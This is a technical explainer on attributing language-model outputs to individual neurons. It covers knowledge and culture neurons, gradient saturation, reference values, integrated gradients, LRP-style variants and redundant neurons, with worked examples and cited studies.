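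The remaining neurons are called culture-general because they contribute to answering questions about many countries, but they are specific to cultural tasks.

Suppressing these neurons, which make up less than 1% of all neurons, lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but had little effect on most general language benchmarks. Yamamoto and colleagues selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but suppressing them also lowered performance on questions about education, family and holidays. The neurons therefore probably don't just store the answers to the questions used to find them.

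The 1% cut-off also has some empirical support. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, suppressing feed-forward neurons beyond the top 1% lowered scores on cultural and general benchmarks at about the same rate, so the additional neurons were not particularly specific to culture.

Yamamoto and colleagues find culture-specific neurons by repeating the selection with questions about one country and adding a z-score filter. For each neuron, they take its score for that country, subtract its average over all 16 countries and divide by the standard deviation. They remove the neuron if the result is below 0.5.

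The z-score measures how unusual a country is for a neuron, but not how much the neuron's score depends on it. Consider two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Score for Japan | Score for each of the other 15 countries | z-score for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 0 | 3.9 |
| E | 10.1 | 10 | 3.9 |

D matters only for Japan, while E matters everywhere and just slightly more for Japan. Both pass easily, but also requiring a minimum difference from the average score would remove E.

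The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. If a neuron's scores are normally distributed, about five of the 16 countries will exceed it. A neuron can thus count as specific to several countries, which may partly explain why suppressing one country's neurons also impaired knowledge of related cultures. Shared customs could produce the same result, so the overlap isn't necessarily an error.

### Does a high score mean stored knowledge?

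Dai and colleagues proposed that the neurons they identified express particular facts, and called them "knowledge neurons". Their proposal started a dispute over what high-scoring neurons contain.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same selection method to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", "those" has to agree with "horses". They took 283 combinations of "this", "that", "these" or "those" with a noun, put each into 1,000 sentences and looked for the neurons BERT uses to predict the first word of the combination.

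Two neurons accounted for most of the pattern. One appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". The other appeared for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Setting the first neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words, including "two" and "several", which weren't part of the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but usually comes before plural nouns.

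By Dai and colleagues' own measures, these grammar neurons are about as localised as the neurons for facts, and they are in the same late layers. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store "token expression patterns", which are tendencies to produce certain words in certain contexts. The effect on "scattered" supports this, because the effect follows how often words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

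They also argue that the effects are too weak for the neurons to be where the knowledge is stored. In the test with the largest drop, BERT preferred the correct word in 100% of sentences before they changed the neurons and in 94.8% afterwards. For facts, they cite results from Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. This argument is less convincing than the one about word patterns, because other neurons may hold the same information, in which case we would expect a small effect even if these neurons did store knowledge.

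In a separate test, Niu and colleagues used ROME, an editing method that rewrites feed-forward weights, to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". If knowing a fact includes knowing its obvious consequences, the edit changed something narrower than knowledge. Because the test concerns weight editing, it provides little evidence about whether an attribution score picked the right neurons.

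Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small aren't specific to their facts. He scored the layer's 3,072 neurons with integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts and listed the top 20 for each. Eight neurons appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". On average, 7.3 neurons per list belonged to a set of 27 that he had already identified as controlling how the layer adjusts predictions, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

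Some of these neurons push the prediction towards words such as "the", "in" and "and". For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already favours "moon" when it reaches the last feed-forward block. Adding the output of the five most closely linked neurons shifts the prediction towards "the", and adding the rest of the block shifts it back towards "moon". Balogh saw this pattern on 10 of 12 prompts.

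Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 prompts, barely changed on two and fell on one. If these neurons stored the facts, setting them to zero should have lowered the probability.

How surprising this is depends on how Balogh ranked the neurons, which he does not specify. If he ranked them by magnitude, many of the top neurons may have had negative scores, and removing them should raise the answer. If he ranked them by signed score, zeroing any one of them alone should lower the answer, so the rise would mean that their combined effect is very different from the sum of their separate effects. In either case, the neurons on the list influence many answers rather than storing a particular one.

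Balogh interprets the result more broadly to mean that the layer amplifies or suppresses facts that attention has already supplied. The evidence comes from one layer of one small model. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the neurons for different types of fact in BERT, which reads the text on both sides of the blank. The two results don't contradict each other. Earlier layers of GPT-2 could also contain neurons more specific to particular facts.

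### Specific to an output or needed for it

A general-purpose neuron can still be relevant. A neuron is specific to an output if it scores high there and low on most other prompts, but it can be necessary without being specific. When Balogh zeroed 20 of his control neurons, which aren't specific, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 31.79 to 32.44, meaning the model predicted the text less well. These neurons can therefore help with more common predictions even though they can hurt factual completions.

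Shilov and colleagues remove the always-on neurons from their groups but leave them running in the sufficiency test. The median divergence from the original prediction is 0.053 when the six "an" neurons and four always-on neurons are running, and 3.15 when only the four always-on neurons are, so the always-on neurons can't produce the result without the group.

The paper doesn't report what the six neurons do without the other four, so we don't know whether the six are enough in those layers. The six explain why the word starts with a vowel, and the four may do something that almost every prediction depends on.

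Leaving the always-on neurons active in the layer test also prevents groups from wrongly looking sufficient. Suppose the always-on neurons alone could preserve the prediction on some prompt. If the layer test switched them off, the layers would look necessary. Almost any group would then look sufficient, because the always-on neurons would be running again in the sufficiency test. With them active in both tests, the prediction survives the layer test, so the prompt doesn't count. The separate test of whether the group is necessary also helps prevent this mistake.

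The links between neurons are already adjusted for how often each neuron appears, but this adjustment is weak for very common neurons. Two neurons that each appear on 20% of ten million lists would appear together about 400,000 times by chance. By the same rough calculation that gave 35 coincidences for rarer neurons, a z-score of 8 requires only about 5,000 more, or 1.3% above chance. Because very common neurons can pass the threshold with only a slight association, it makes sense to remove them by a separate rule.

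Whether to discard general-purpose neurons depends on what the list is for. A researcher comparing two answers can leave them out, since they contribute to both. Someone who wants to know which neurons can safely be removed from a model should keep them in the list. A frequency discount would mislead that person, because a neuron in 99 of 100 clusters gets a discounted score of zero even if ablating it would change the answer more than ablating any other neuron. Reporting the original score and the neuron's frequency separately is safer, because the discounted score no longer estimates the effect of ablation.

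## Saturated neurons, silent neurons and the choice of reference value

The confidence neuron's scores matched the exact effects of ablation because the gaps between logits shrank linearly as its activation rose. When the target changes nonlinearly with activation, a gradient-times-activation score can be badly wrong, because the gradient measures the slope only at the neuron's current activation. Even an accurate score can be misleading if the reference value is poorly chosen.

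### Flat regions and thresholds

Suppose the target depends on a neuron's activation as f(h) = 1 − max(0, 1 − h). The target rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At h = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, although ablation would lower the target by 1. This is called saturation. The neuron has already had its full effect, so a small change in its activation doesn't change the target.

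*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, uses this function to show that gradients violate a requirement called sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) works through the same case with a reference of 0 and an input of 2.

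A threshold causes the opposite error. Let f(h) = max(0, h − 1), so the neuron has no effect until its activation passes 1. At h = 2 the gradient is 1 and the score is 2, but ablation lowers the target only from 1 to 0. The straight line assumes that the first unit of activation had as much effect as the second. The two errors depend on the activation as follows:

| Activation | Saturating: score | Saturating: true effect | Threshold: score | Threshold: true effect |
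|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Both scores jump as the activation passes 1, while the true effects change smoothly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives an example with a threshold of 10. When the input is just above 10, it gets a score slightly over 10 and the bias gets −10. The two scores still add up to the correct output, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the error.

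That paper's method, DeepLIFT, replaces slopes with differences from a reference. In the saturating example, the target changes by 1 while the activation changes by 2. The ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation gives the correct score of 1.

Saturation is the more harmful error for someone who tests only the highest-scoring neurons, because a neuron that the output depends on completely can score too low to be tested.

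### Saturation in the softmax

A transformer applies softmax in every attention head and at the output, and the gradient of softmax approaches zero when one input is much larger than the others.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and attending fully to the first adds 3 to the target while attending to the second adds nothing. The weight on the first position is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its lead in attention score. An earlier neuron with an activation of 8 supplies the whole lead, so d = 8 and the weight is 0.9997. Raising the activation further barely raises the weight, so the target's gradient with respect to the activation is only 0.001 and the neuron's score is 0.008. If we ablate the neuron, d falls to 0, the weight falls to 0.5 and the target falls by 1.5, which is nearly 190 times the score.

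One remedy is to use the straight line only as far as the attention scores and then recompute the softmax exactly. In this example, the line correctly predicts that ablation lowers d by 8, and the recomputed weight of 0.5 gives the right answer. This adds little computation because it doesn't require rerunning the rest of the model.

The output softmax can saturate in the same way. If there are two possible tokens and a neuron gives one of them a logit lead of 6, that token has a probability of 0.9975. When the target is the log-probability, the neuron scores only 0.015, although ablating it lowers the log-probability by 0.69. The score and the ablation effect are both 6 when the target is the logit difference. A logit-difference target avoids saturation at the output, but the attention heads can still saturate whichever target is used.

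Recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, have a similar problem because their memory units use sigmoid and tanh functions, which flatten at both ends. Shrikumar and colleagues say that DeepLIFT can handle these units.

### Noisy gradients in deep networks

The slope at a single point can also be misleading when the function has no long flat region. For example, f(h) = h + 0.01 × sin(1000h) is a straight line with a tiny ripple. Ablating the neuron from h = 2 to 0 lowers the target by about 2.01. The ripple barely affects this value, but its slope ranges from −10 to 10. At h = 2 the gradient is −2.7, giving a score of −5.3, which has the wrong sign. At h = 2.003 the gradient is 3.3 and the score is 6.7.

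Deep networks can behave like this because the backward pass multiplies slopes from many layers. A small change in the input alters some of these slopes, and the changes compound. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem gradient shattering and says it causes the noisy scores that gradient-times-input methods give in deep models. The effect can be severe. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which scored input tokens in GPT-2 Small, gradient times input located a verb's subject no more often than random scores did.

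Averaging gradients over nearby inputs helps because the average slope over an interval depends only on the function's values at the two ends. Between h = 1.9 and h = 2.1, the line rises by 0.2, and the ripple can add or subtract at most 0.02. Dividing by the interval's length gives an average slope between 0.9 and 1.1, so the score is between 1.8 and 2.2. SmoothGrad, a method from image classification, approximates such an average by adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the gradients.

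The amount of noise is hard to choose. Too little leaves the ripple in place, while too much mixes in inputs on which the model behaves differently. Arras and colleagues point out that there is usually no ground truth for tuning it. Every noisy copy also needs its own backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients solved the problem in large transformers.

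### Zero, the average or a matched prompt

A reference value of zero misses silent neurons, such as neuron C in the earlier table, even when their silence carries information. Suppose a neuron is active after singular nouns and lowers the logit of "are" relative to "is". It is silent on the prompt "The parents", and this is part of the reason the model predicts "are".

The following invented neurons show how much the reference value matters. The prompt is "The parents", the matched prompt is "The parent", and the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

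| | Active on singular nouns | Active on plural nouns | Always near 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Average over a dataset | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Activation on matched prompt | 3 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score, zero reference | 0 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Score, average reference | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Score, matched reference | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With a zero reference, the neuron whose activation is always near 5 ranks first, and the singular neuron goes undetected. An average reference corrects both problems, while a matched reference limits the scores to what differs between the two prompts.

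The third neuron's score is also less reliable with a zero reference, because the error of the straight-line estimate depends on the squared distance to the reference. The distance from 5.2 to 0 is 26 times the distance from 5.2 to 5, so with constant curvature the error would be almost 700 times as large.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted how often neurons take each value and found that most were centred on zero, but a minority were not. One had two peaks, neither at zero. The average can be a poor reference for a neuron with two peaks. If the neuron alternates between −3 and 3, its average is 0, a value it may never take. Pochinkov et al. therefore suggest peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value as the reference and replaces the activation with it.

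They compared references by ablating a random half of the neurons in several models. The results for Mistral 7B, which predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time before ablation, were as follows:

| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common value | 51.3% |
| Average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Activations from random inputs | 17.9–27.0% |

In their account, ablation does damage by removing what the neuron computed on this prompt, and it can also do damage by putting the rest of the network in a state it rarely encounters. Replacing the neuron's activation with any constant removes the same information, so the differences between the first three rows should reflect the second kind of damage. These differences are small, and the ranking of the constants varied between models. In an image transformer the three constants performed about equally well, and in RoBERTa, a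 model similar to BERT, zero did best when 90% of the neurons were ablated.

Pochinkov and colleagues used "neurons" to mean coordinates inside attention heads, so the results may not apply to feed-forward neurons. The poor result for random inputs isn't evidence against matched prompts, since activations from "The parent" should fit much better into a run on "The parents" than activations from random text.

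Someone has to write a matched prompt, which is easy for subject-verb agreement but difficult for an open-ended answer, where it may not be clear what the alternative should be. Using an average only requires running the model once over a dataset, and using zero requires no extra runs. When no matched prompt is available, I expect an average to be a safer default than zero for neurons that rest far from zero. For the many neurons that rest near zero, the choice between the two should make little difference.

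### Why normalisation makes the scores cancel

Even with a suitable reference, scores over the residual stream have a problem that comes from the final normalisation step. Write x for the residual vector just before this step. As noted earlier, multiplying x by a positive number α leaves the logits unchanged, so every target computed from them satisfies

f(αx) = f(x)

Differentiating as before gives

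x₁ × df/dx₁ + x₂ × df/dx₂ + … = 0

The scores of all the entries therefore sum to zero, however confident the model is. (In practice the sum is only about zero, because RMSNorm adds a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero.)

For example, let x = (3, 4) and let the target be the first entry after normalisation. The divisor is 3.54, so the target is 0.85. The scores are 0.54 for the first entry and −0.54 for the second.

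The second entry's negative score reflects a real effect. Setting that entry to zero shrinks the divisor and raises the target from 0.85 to 1.41, so the true effect is −0.57, close to the score. The first entry's score is less accurate, because setting that entry to zero lowers the target by the full 0.85. The scores are tolerable estimates of the effects of ablation, but they can't be read as shares of the target because they sum to zero.

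The direct scores of the embedding and of everything the layers added to it also sum to zero. If the scores of the contributions that favour the answer total 4, the scores of the rest must total −4, even if those contributions only enlarge the divisor.

The same thing happens inside the network because each block starts by normalising its input. If a block's output has a score of 4, the ordinary backward pass through that block gives its inputs scores that sum to zero. The earlier components that supplied those inputs therefore get no net credit for the block's output.

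### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation and thresholds by averaging the slope over the whole path from the reference to the actual activation. With reference r, the score of a single neuron is

(h − r) × ∫₀¹ f′(r + α(h − r)) dα

where f′ is the gradient and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual activation. In the saturating example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, the true effect. In the threshold example the gradient is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, which again gives 1.

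For one neuron, integrated gradients always gives the exact effect of ablation, because integrating the slope along the path gives the total change in the target. But ablating the neuron directly gives the same answer with one forward pass, so integrated gradients saves computation only when many activations move along the path together. The scores then add up to the total change in the target, but an individual score may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

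A computer approximates the integral by taking the gradient at a number of points. Of ten points at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0, four lie in the sloping part of the saturating example and one lies at the corner. If the software treats the slope at the corner as zero, the score is 0.8 instead of 1.

An average over only a few points can also miss the slope completely. Suppose the target rises from 0 to 1 in the first 5% of the path and is flat afterwards. Ten evenly spaced points, starting at 10%, all lie in the flat part, so the score is 0. With a hundred points, it is about 1. The average also includes noise from the flat part, which is 95% of the path here. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how gradients from saturated parts of the path affect the result.

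When researchers apply the method to neurons inside the model, they also have to decide what moves along the path. Arora and colleagues describe three versions:

- Conductance moves the model's input from the reference to the actual input. At each step, it multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation during that step, then adds up the products.
- IG-inputs also moves the input, but it multiplies the neuron's average gradient by the total change in its activation.
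- IG-activations moves the activation itself, as in the formula above.

Conductance and IG-inputs can disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second, while the target's gradient with respect to the neuron is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. Conductance is 0 because the gradient is 0 whenever the activation is changing. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change in activation of 1, which gives a score of 1.

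All three need a reference value. For paths that start at the input, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists options such as zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text. It says the choice can change the scores dramatically. The path can also pass through values that don't correspond to any real text.

The computation time for integrated gradients depends on the number of points and how many neurons share a path. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025) ran an experiment on Llama2-7B that took 19.3 seconds on average with integrated gradients and 0.15 seconds with the ordinary gradient.

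### Holding parts of the network constant

LRP and the methods derived from it avoid the long path by changing the backward pass. They use a rule for each operation instead of approximating the whole network with a single linear function. The rules are designed to keep the total score the same from layer to layer, except for the part assigned to the biases.

Arras and colleagues prove that LRP scores can be calculated as gradient-times-activation with a modified gradient. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, which takes one call to the "detach" function in the PyTorch library. Like the ordinary score, LRP calculated this way takes one forward and one backward pass.

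The main variants treat a transformer's operations as follows:

| Operation | Ordinary gradient | LRP for transformers | AttnLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation divisor | Varies | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Attention weights | Vary | Constant | Vary | Constant |
| Smooth nonlinear function | Slope at the input | Output divided by input | Output divided by input | Output divided by input |

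Holding the divisor constant prevents the cancellation because normalisation then just multiplies by a fixed number. In the example with x = (3, 4), the divisor stays at 3.54, so the first entry scores 3/3.54 = 0.85 and the second scores 0. The scores sum to the target.

This also hides the second entry's real effect of −0.57. The confidence neuron from the previous section works by enlarging the divisor, so its direct score would be zero under LRP, AttnLRP and RelP. The repaired scores are better for dividing the output among the components that produced it, but worse for finding neurons that regulate its scale.

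The third row of the table matters for Llama's neurons, which use a smooth function called SiLU. SiLU multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 2, this number is 0.88, the output is 1.76 and the slope is 1.09, so the ordinary gradient times the input gives 2.18. Holding the 0.88 constant instead gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which equals the change in SiLU's output as z goes from 0 to 2.

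Llama's feed-forward blocks then multiply the result by a second number computed from the same input. The ordinary gradient counts this product twice, as it did the product of two activations in the earlier example. RelP therefore halves the gradient through each factor, which Arora and colleagues call the half rule. They prove that the scores then add up correctly across the block.

AttnLRP differs mainly in how it handles attention. If the attention weights are held constant, a neuron gets credit only for influencing what a head copies, not where it attends. AttnLRP splits the score equally between the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, so neurons that direct attention can get some credit.

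None of these variants solves the problem with the saturated attention head described earlier. LRP and RelP hold the attention weights constant, so they give the neuron with an activation of 8 no credit for its effect on those weights. AttnLRP uses the ordinary gradient times the input for the softmax, so its score for that effect also stays close to zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't fix the two ReLU examples either, although Sundararajan and colleagues group it with DeepLIFT as a method that avoids flat regions by taking large steps. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input when the network is piecewise linear, as both examples are. In the saturating example the ReLU outputs zero, so LRP passes no relevance back and the neuron scores 0. In the threshold example the neuron scores 2 and the bias scores −1.

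The improvement should therefore be largest where normalisation and smooth functions cause most of the error. Consistent with this, *RelP* (2025) reports that its scores track activation patching more closely than ordinary attribution patching does, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of feed-forward blocks.

### Neuron circuits found with RelP

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual feed-forward neurons to find circuits, which are small parts of a model that account for a particular behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of subject-verb agreement, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun comes between the subject and its verb.

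For each pair of prompts, a neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the original and matched prompts, multiplied by the RelP gradient of the logit difference. The scores were averaged over 300 pairs, and the highest-scoring neurons were kept and tested on 40 new pairs. The same neuron at two token positions counted as two units.

The tests ablate neurons by replacing their activations with averages over a dataset. Faithfulness measures how much of the logit difference remains when only the circuit's neurons keep their activations. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same scale but ablates the circuit and keeps the other neurons, so it should be close to zero. If the logit difference is then 0.2, completeness is 0.05. The two measures correspond to sufficiency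 and necessity.

Both measures were nearly perfect with about 200 neurons, which is less than 0.05% of the number of neurons at a single token position. In almost all settings, RelP found better circuits with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten.

Much of the reduction in size came from building circuits from neuron activations instead of the coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs. Even with integrated gradients, this made circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP then closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

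Attention works as usual throughout the tests, so the 200 neurons don't produce the verb by themselves. The prompts also follow fixed templates, which makes it easier for one short list of neurons to work on all of them.

To test the method without matched prompts, Arora and colleagues repeated the scoring with a reference of zero. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, whether they ablated to the average or to zero. The choice of reference apparently didn't affect which method did better, at least on this task.

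They also scored connections between neurons. To exclude indirect routes from the score for a direct connection, they blocked the gradient through the feed-forward neurons in between. Keeping a tenth of the candidate connections among 1,000 neurons preserved more than 80% of the logit difference.

A second study used the instruction-tuned version of the model and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a score of at least 0.5% of the target. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another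 state.

Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

The evidence for the six groups is weaker because people selected the 23 neurons by their descriptions and chose a multiplier for each group. The target was also the sum of the five highest logits, which is ambiguous in the same way as raw logits. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand and acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

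### Comparing gradients with measured slopes

Zhao and colleagues tested the gradient more directly by changing activations. They gave seven models, including BERT and Llama 2, factual prompts that the models answered correctly. For randomly chosen neurons, they shifted the activation in steps of 0.2, up to 10 in either direction, and recorded the probability of the correct answer.

They call a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability is at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. More than 92% of the sampled neurons were linear in six of the models, compared with 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope of the fitted line is the neuron empirical gradient.

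The computed gradients matched the size of these slopes very well but not their direction. The average correlation was 0.961 when Zhao and colleagues ignored signs and −0.429 when they included them. Their correction, NeurGrad, reverses the sign of the computed gradient unless the activation is positive. Its correlation with the measured slopes ranged from 0.59 for the Qwen model to 1.00 for Llama2-70B, and it took hardly longer to compute than the gradient alone.

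The sign mismatch is strange, because a correctly computed gradient must have the same sign as the effect of a small enough shift. Saturation could make a gradient too small, but it couldn't give a nearly linear neuron's gradient the wrong sign. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, and elsewhere it defines the measured slope as the ordinary derivative.

One possible explanation is that the experiment moved activations away from zero instead of adding the shift to them. A shift of 0.2 would then turn −1 into −1.2, and the measured slope would have the opposite sign from the gradient for every negative activation. NeurGrad corrects exactly this pattern, but confirming this explanation would require checking the code.

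Either way, the gradient-times-activation score already includes the correction, because multiplying NeurGrad by the absolute value of the activation gives the activation times the gradient, including its sign. The finding is therefore a reason to be cautious about ranking neurons by signed gradients alone.

The high share of linear neurons is encouraging for straight-line estimates, but most random neurons have tiny effects, which tend to look linear. Zhao and colleagues also tested the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt, and between 88% and 96% were linear in the four models they report. This selection leaves out saturated neurons, whose gradients are close to zero. The tests also shifted activations by at most 2, so they are weak evidence about ablating a neuron with an activation of 8, where a straight-line estimate is most likely to fail.

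## Redundant neurons and networks that compensate

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of ablating one neuron can miss a neuron that the output depends on. If a second neuron does the same job, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

### Two neurons with the same job

Suppose the target is f = min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Their sum is 2, so the target is at its maximum of 1 and both gradients are zero, which gives both neurons a score of zero. Ablating either neuron alone, by setting its activation to zero, also leaves the target unchanged because the sum is still 1. But ablating both lowers the target to 0.

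The saturated neuron in the previous section scored zero because its gradient poorly predicted the effect of ablating it. Here the gradient and ablation agree, but the missing effect appears only when both neurons are removed. Even an exact method cannot detect it by removing one neuron at a time.

Integrated gradients can identify the pair, but only if both activations move along the path together. The sum then runs from 0 to 2, so each gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and each neuron scores 0.5. If only a moves while b stays at 1, the sum runs from 1 to 2, where the target is constant, so a scores 0.

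The joint path has a weakness of its own, which shows up in a target that needs both neurons, such as max(0, a + b − 1):

| | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, each neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of ablating one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron moves | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both move | 0.5 | 0.5 |

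Integrated gradients along the joint path gives each neuron 0.5 in both cases, so the score doesn't distinguish a neuron that is safe to remove from one whose removal destroys the output. Distinguishing them requires ablating the neurons both separately and together.

### Every combination of the "an" neurons

Shilov and colleagues did this for the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Six neurons have 64 subsets, and they tested all of them on 100 prompts where the group had already proved necessary and sufficient. As in the sufficiency test, they set the other feed-forward neurons in those six layers to zero, except the four always-on ones. Some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer:

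| Neurons kept | Mean divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself. Keeping only that neuron lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Neurons outside the group in these layers can't be compensating for its removal, because they are already off. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting".

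Some of this redundancy may come from the softmax. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, a vowel word and a consonant word. Each of six neurons adds 2 to the vowel word's lead in logits, and without them the lead is −4 (the numbers are invented):

| Neurons removed | Lead | Probability of the vowel word | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
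| 6 | −4 | 0.02 | 4.0 |

Every neuron contributes the same amount to the lead, whichever others are present. With the log-probability as the target, each neuron scores 0.0007 because the output softmax is saturated. Using a logit difference instead, as in the previous section, avoids this and gives each neuron a score of 2, but it doesn't correct the scores for min(1, a + b). Shilov and colleagues report only divergences for the subsets, so we don't know how much of the redundancy in the real group comes from the softmax.

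Their method could find these neurons partly because it keeps the top five in each layer, however small their scores. A fixed minimum score might have excluded them.

Other groups are much less redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of them, neuron 6,134 in layer 23, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would identify this neuron.

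Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested larger groups of neurons on questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then measured the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba".

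In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the effect of a subset of neurons was typically about 80% of the sum of their separate effects, so that sum was a reasonable guide for these groups. However, the selection of neurons favours this result. Yavuz picked six neurons for their measured individual effects and six for their gradient-based estimates, so a fully redundant neuron had little chance of being included.

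Replacing all 12 activations made "Simba" (or its equivalent) overtake the right answer on 28 of the 32 questions. On 17 of these, replacing either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough. This resembles the case where both neurons are needed, because the model gives the right answer only if both subsets keep their normal activations. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the right answer started with a small lead. They appeared on 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4 and on 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

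### Attention that moves to a similar position

Redundancy can also arise inside a single attention head. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) consider a head whose attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first two positions supply the same information, which adds 1 to the target per unit of weight, and the third adds nothing, so the head contributes 1.

Attention weights sum to 1, so if an experimenter lowers the first position's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax), the weight moves to the second position and the contribution remains 1. The weight moves to the third position, and the contribution falls to 0, only when the first two positions' scores are both low.

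The gradient has the same problem. Write w for a position's attention weight, v for what it adds to the target per unit of weight, and s for its attention score. Then

df/ds = w × (v − weighted average of v over all positions)

The average here is 1, so the gradient for each of the first two positions is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Neurons that raised these attention scores get no credit for doing so. Recomputing the softmax exactly, which was the remedy for the saturated head in the previous section, doesn't help here because changing one score really has no effect.

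GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It recomputes each attention softmax at a temperature of 2, which means halving the attention scores first. This spreads the weights more evenly.
2. It treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, as LRP for transformers does.
3. It applies the half rule to gated neurons, as RelP does, and extends it to two products in attention: attention weights times the vectors they copy, and queries times keys (the vectors that determine the attention scores).

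If the attention scores are 4, 4 and 0, the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives 0.0045 for each of the first two positions. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the weights to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula then gives 0.030. The third position now has enough weight to lower the average, so the first two no longer cancel each other out.

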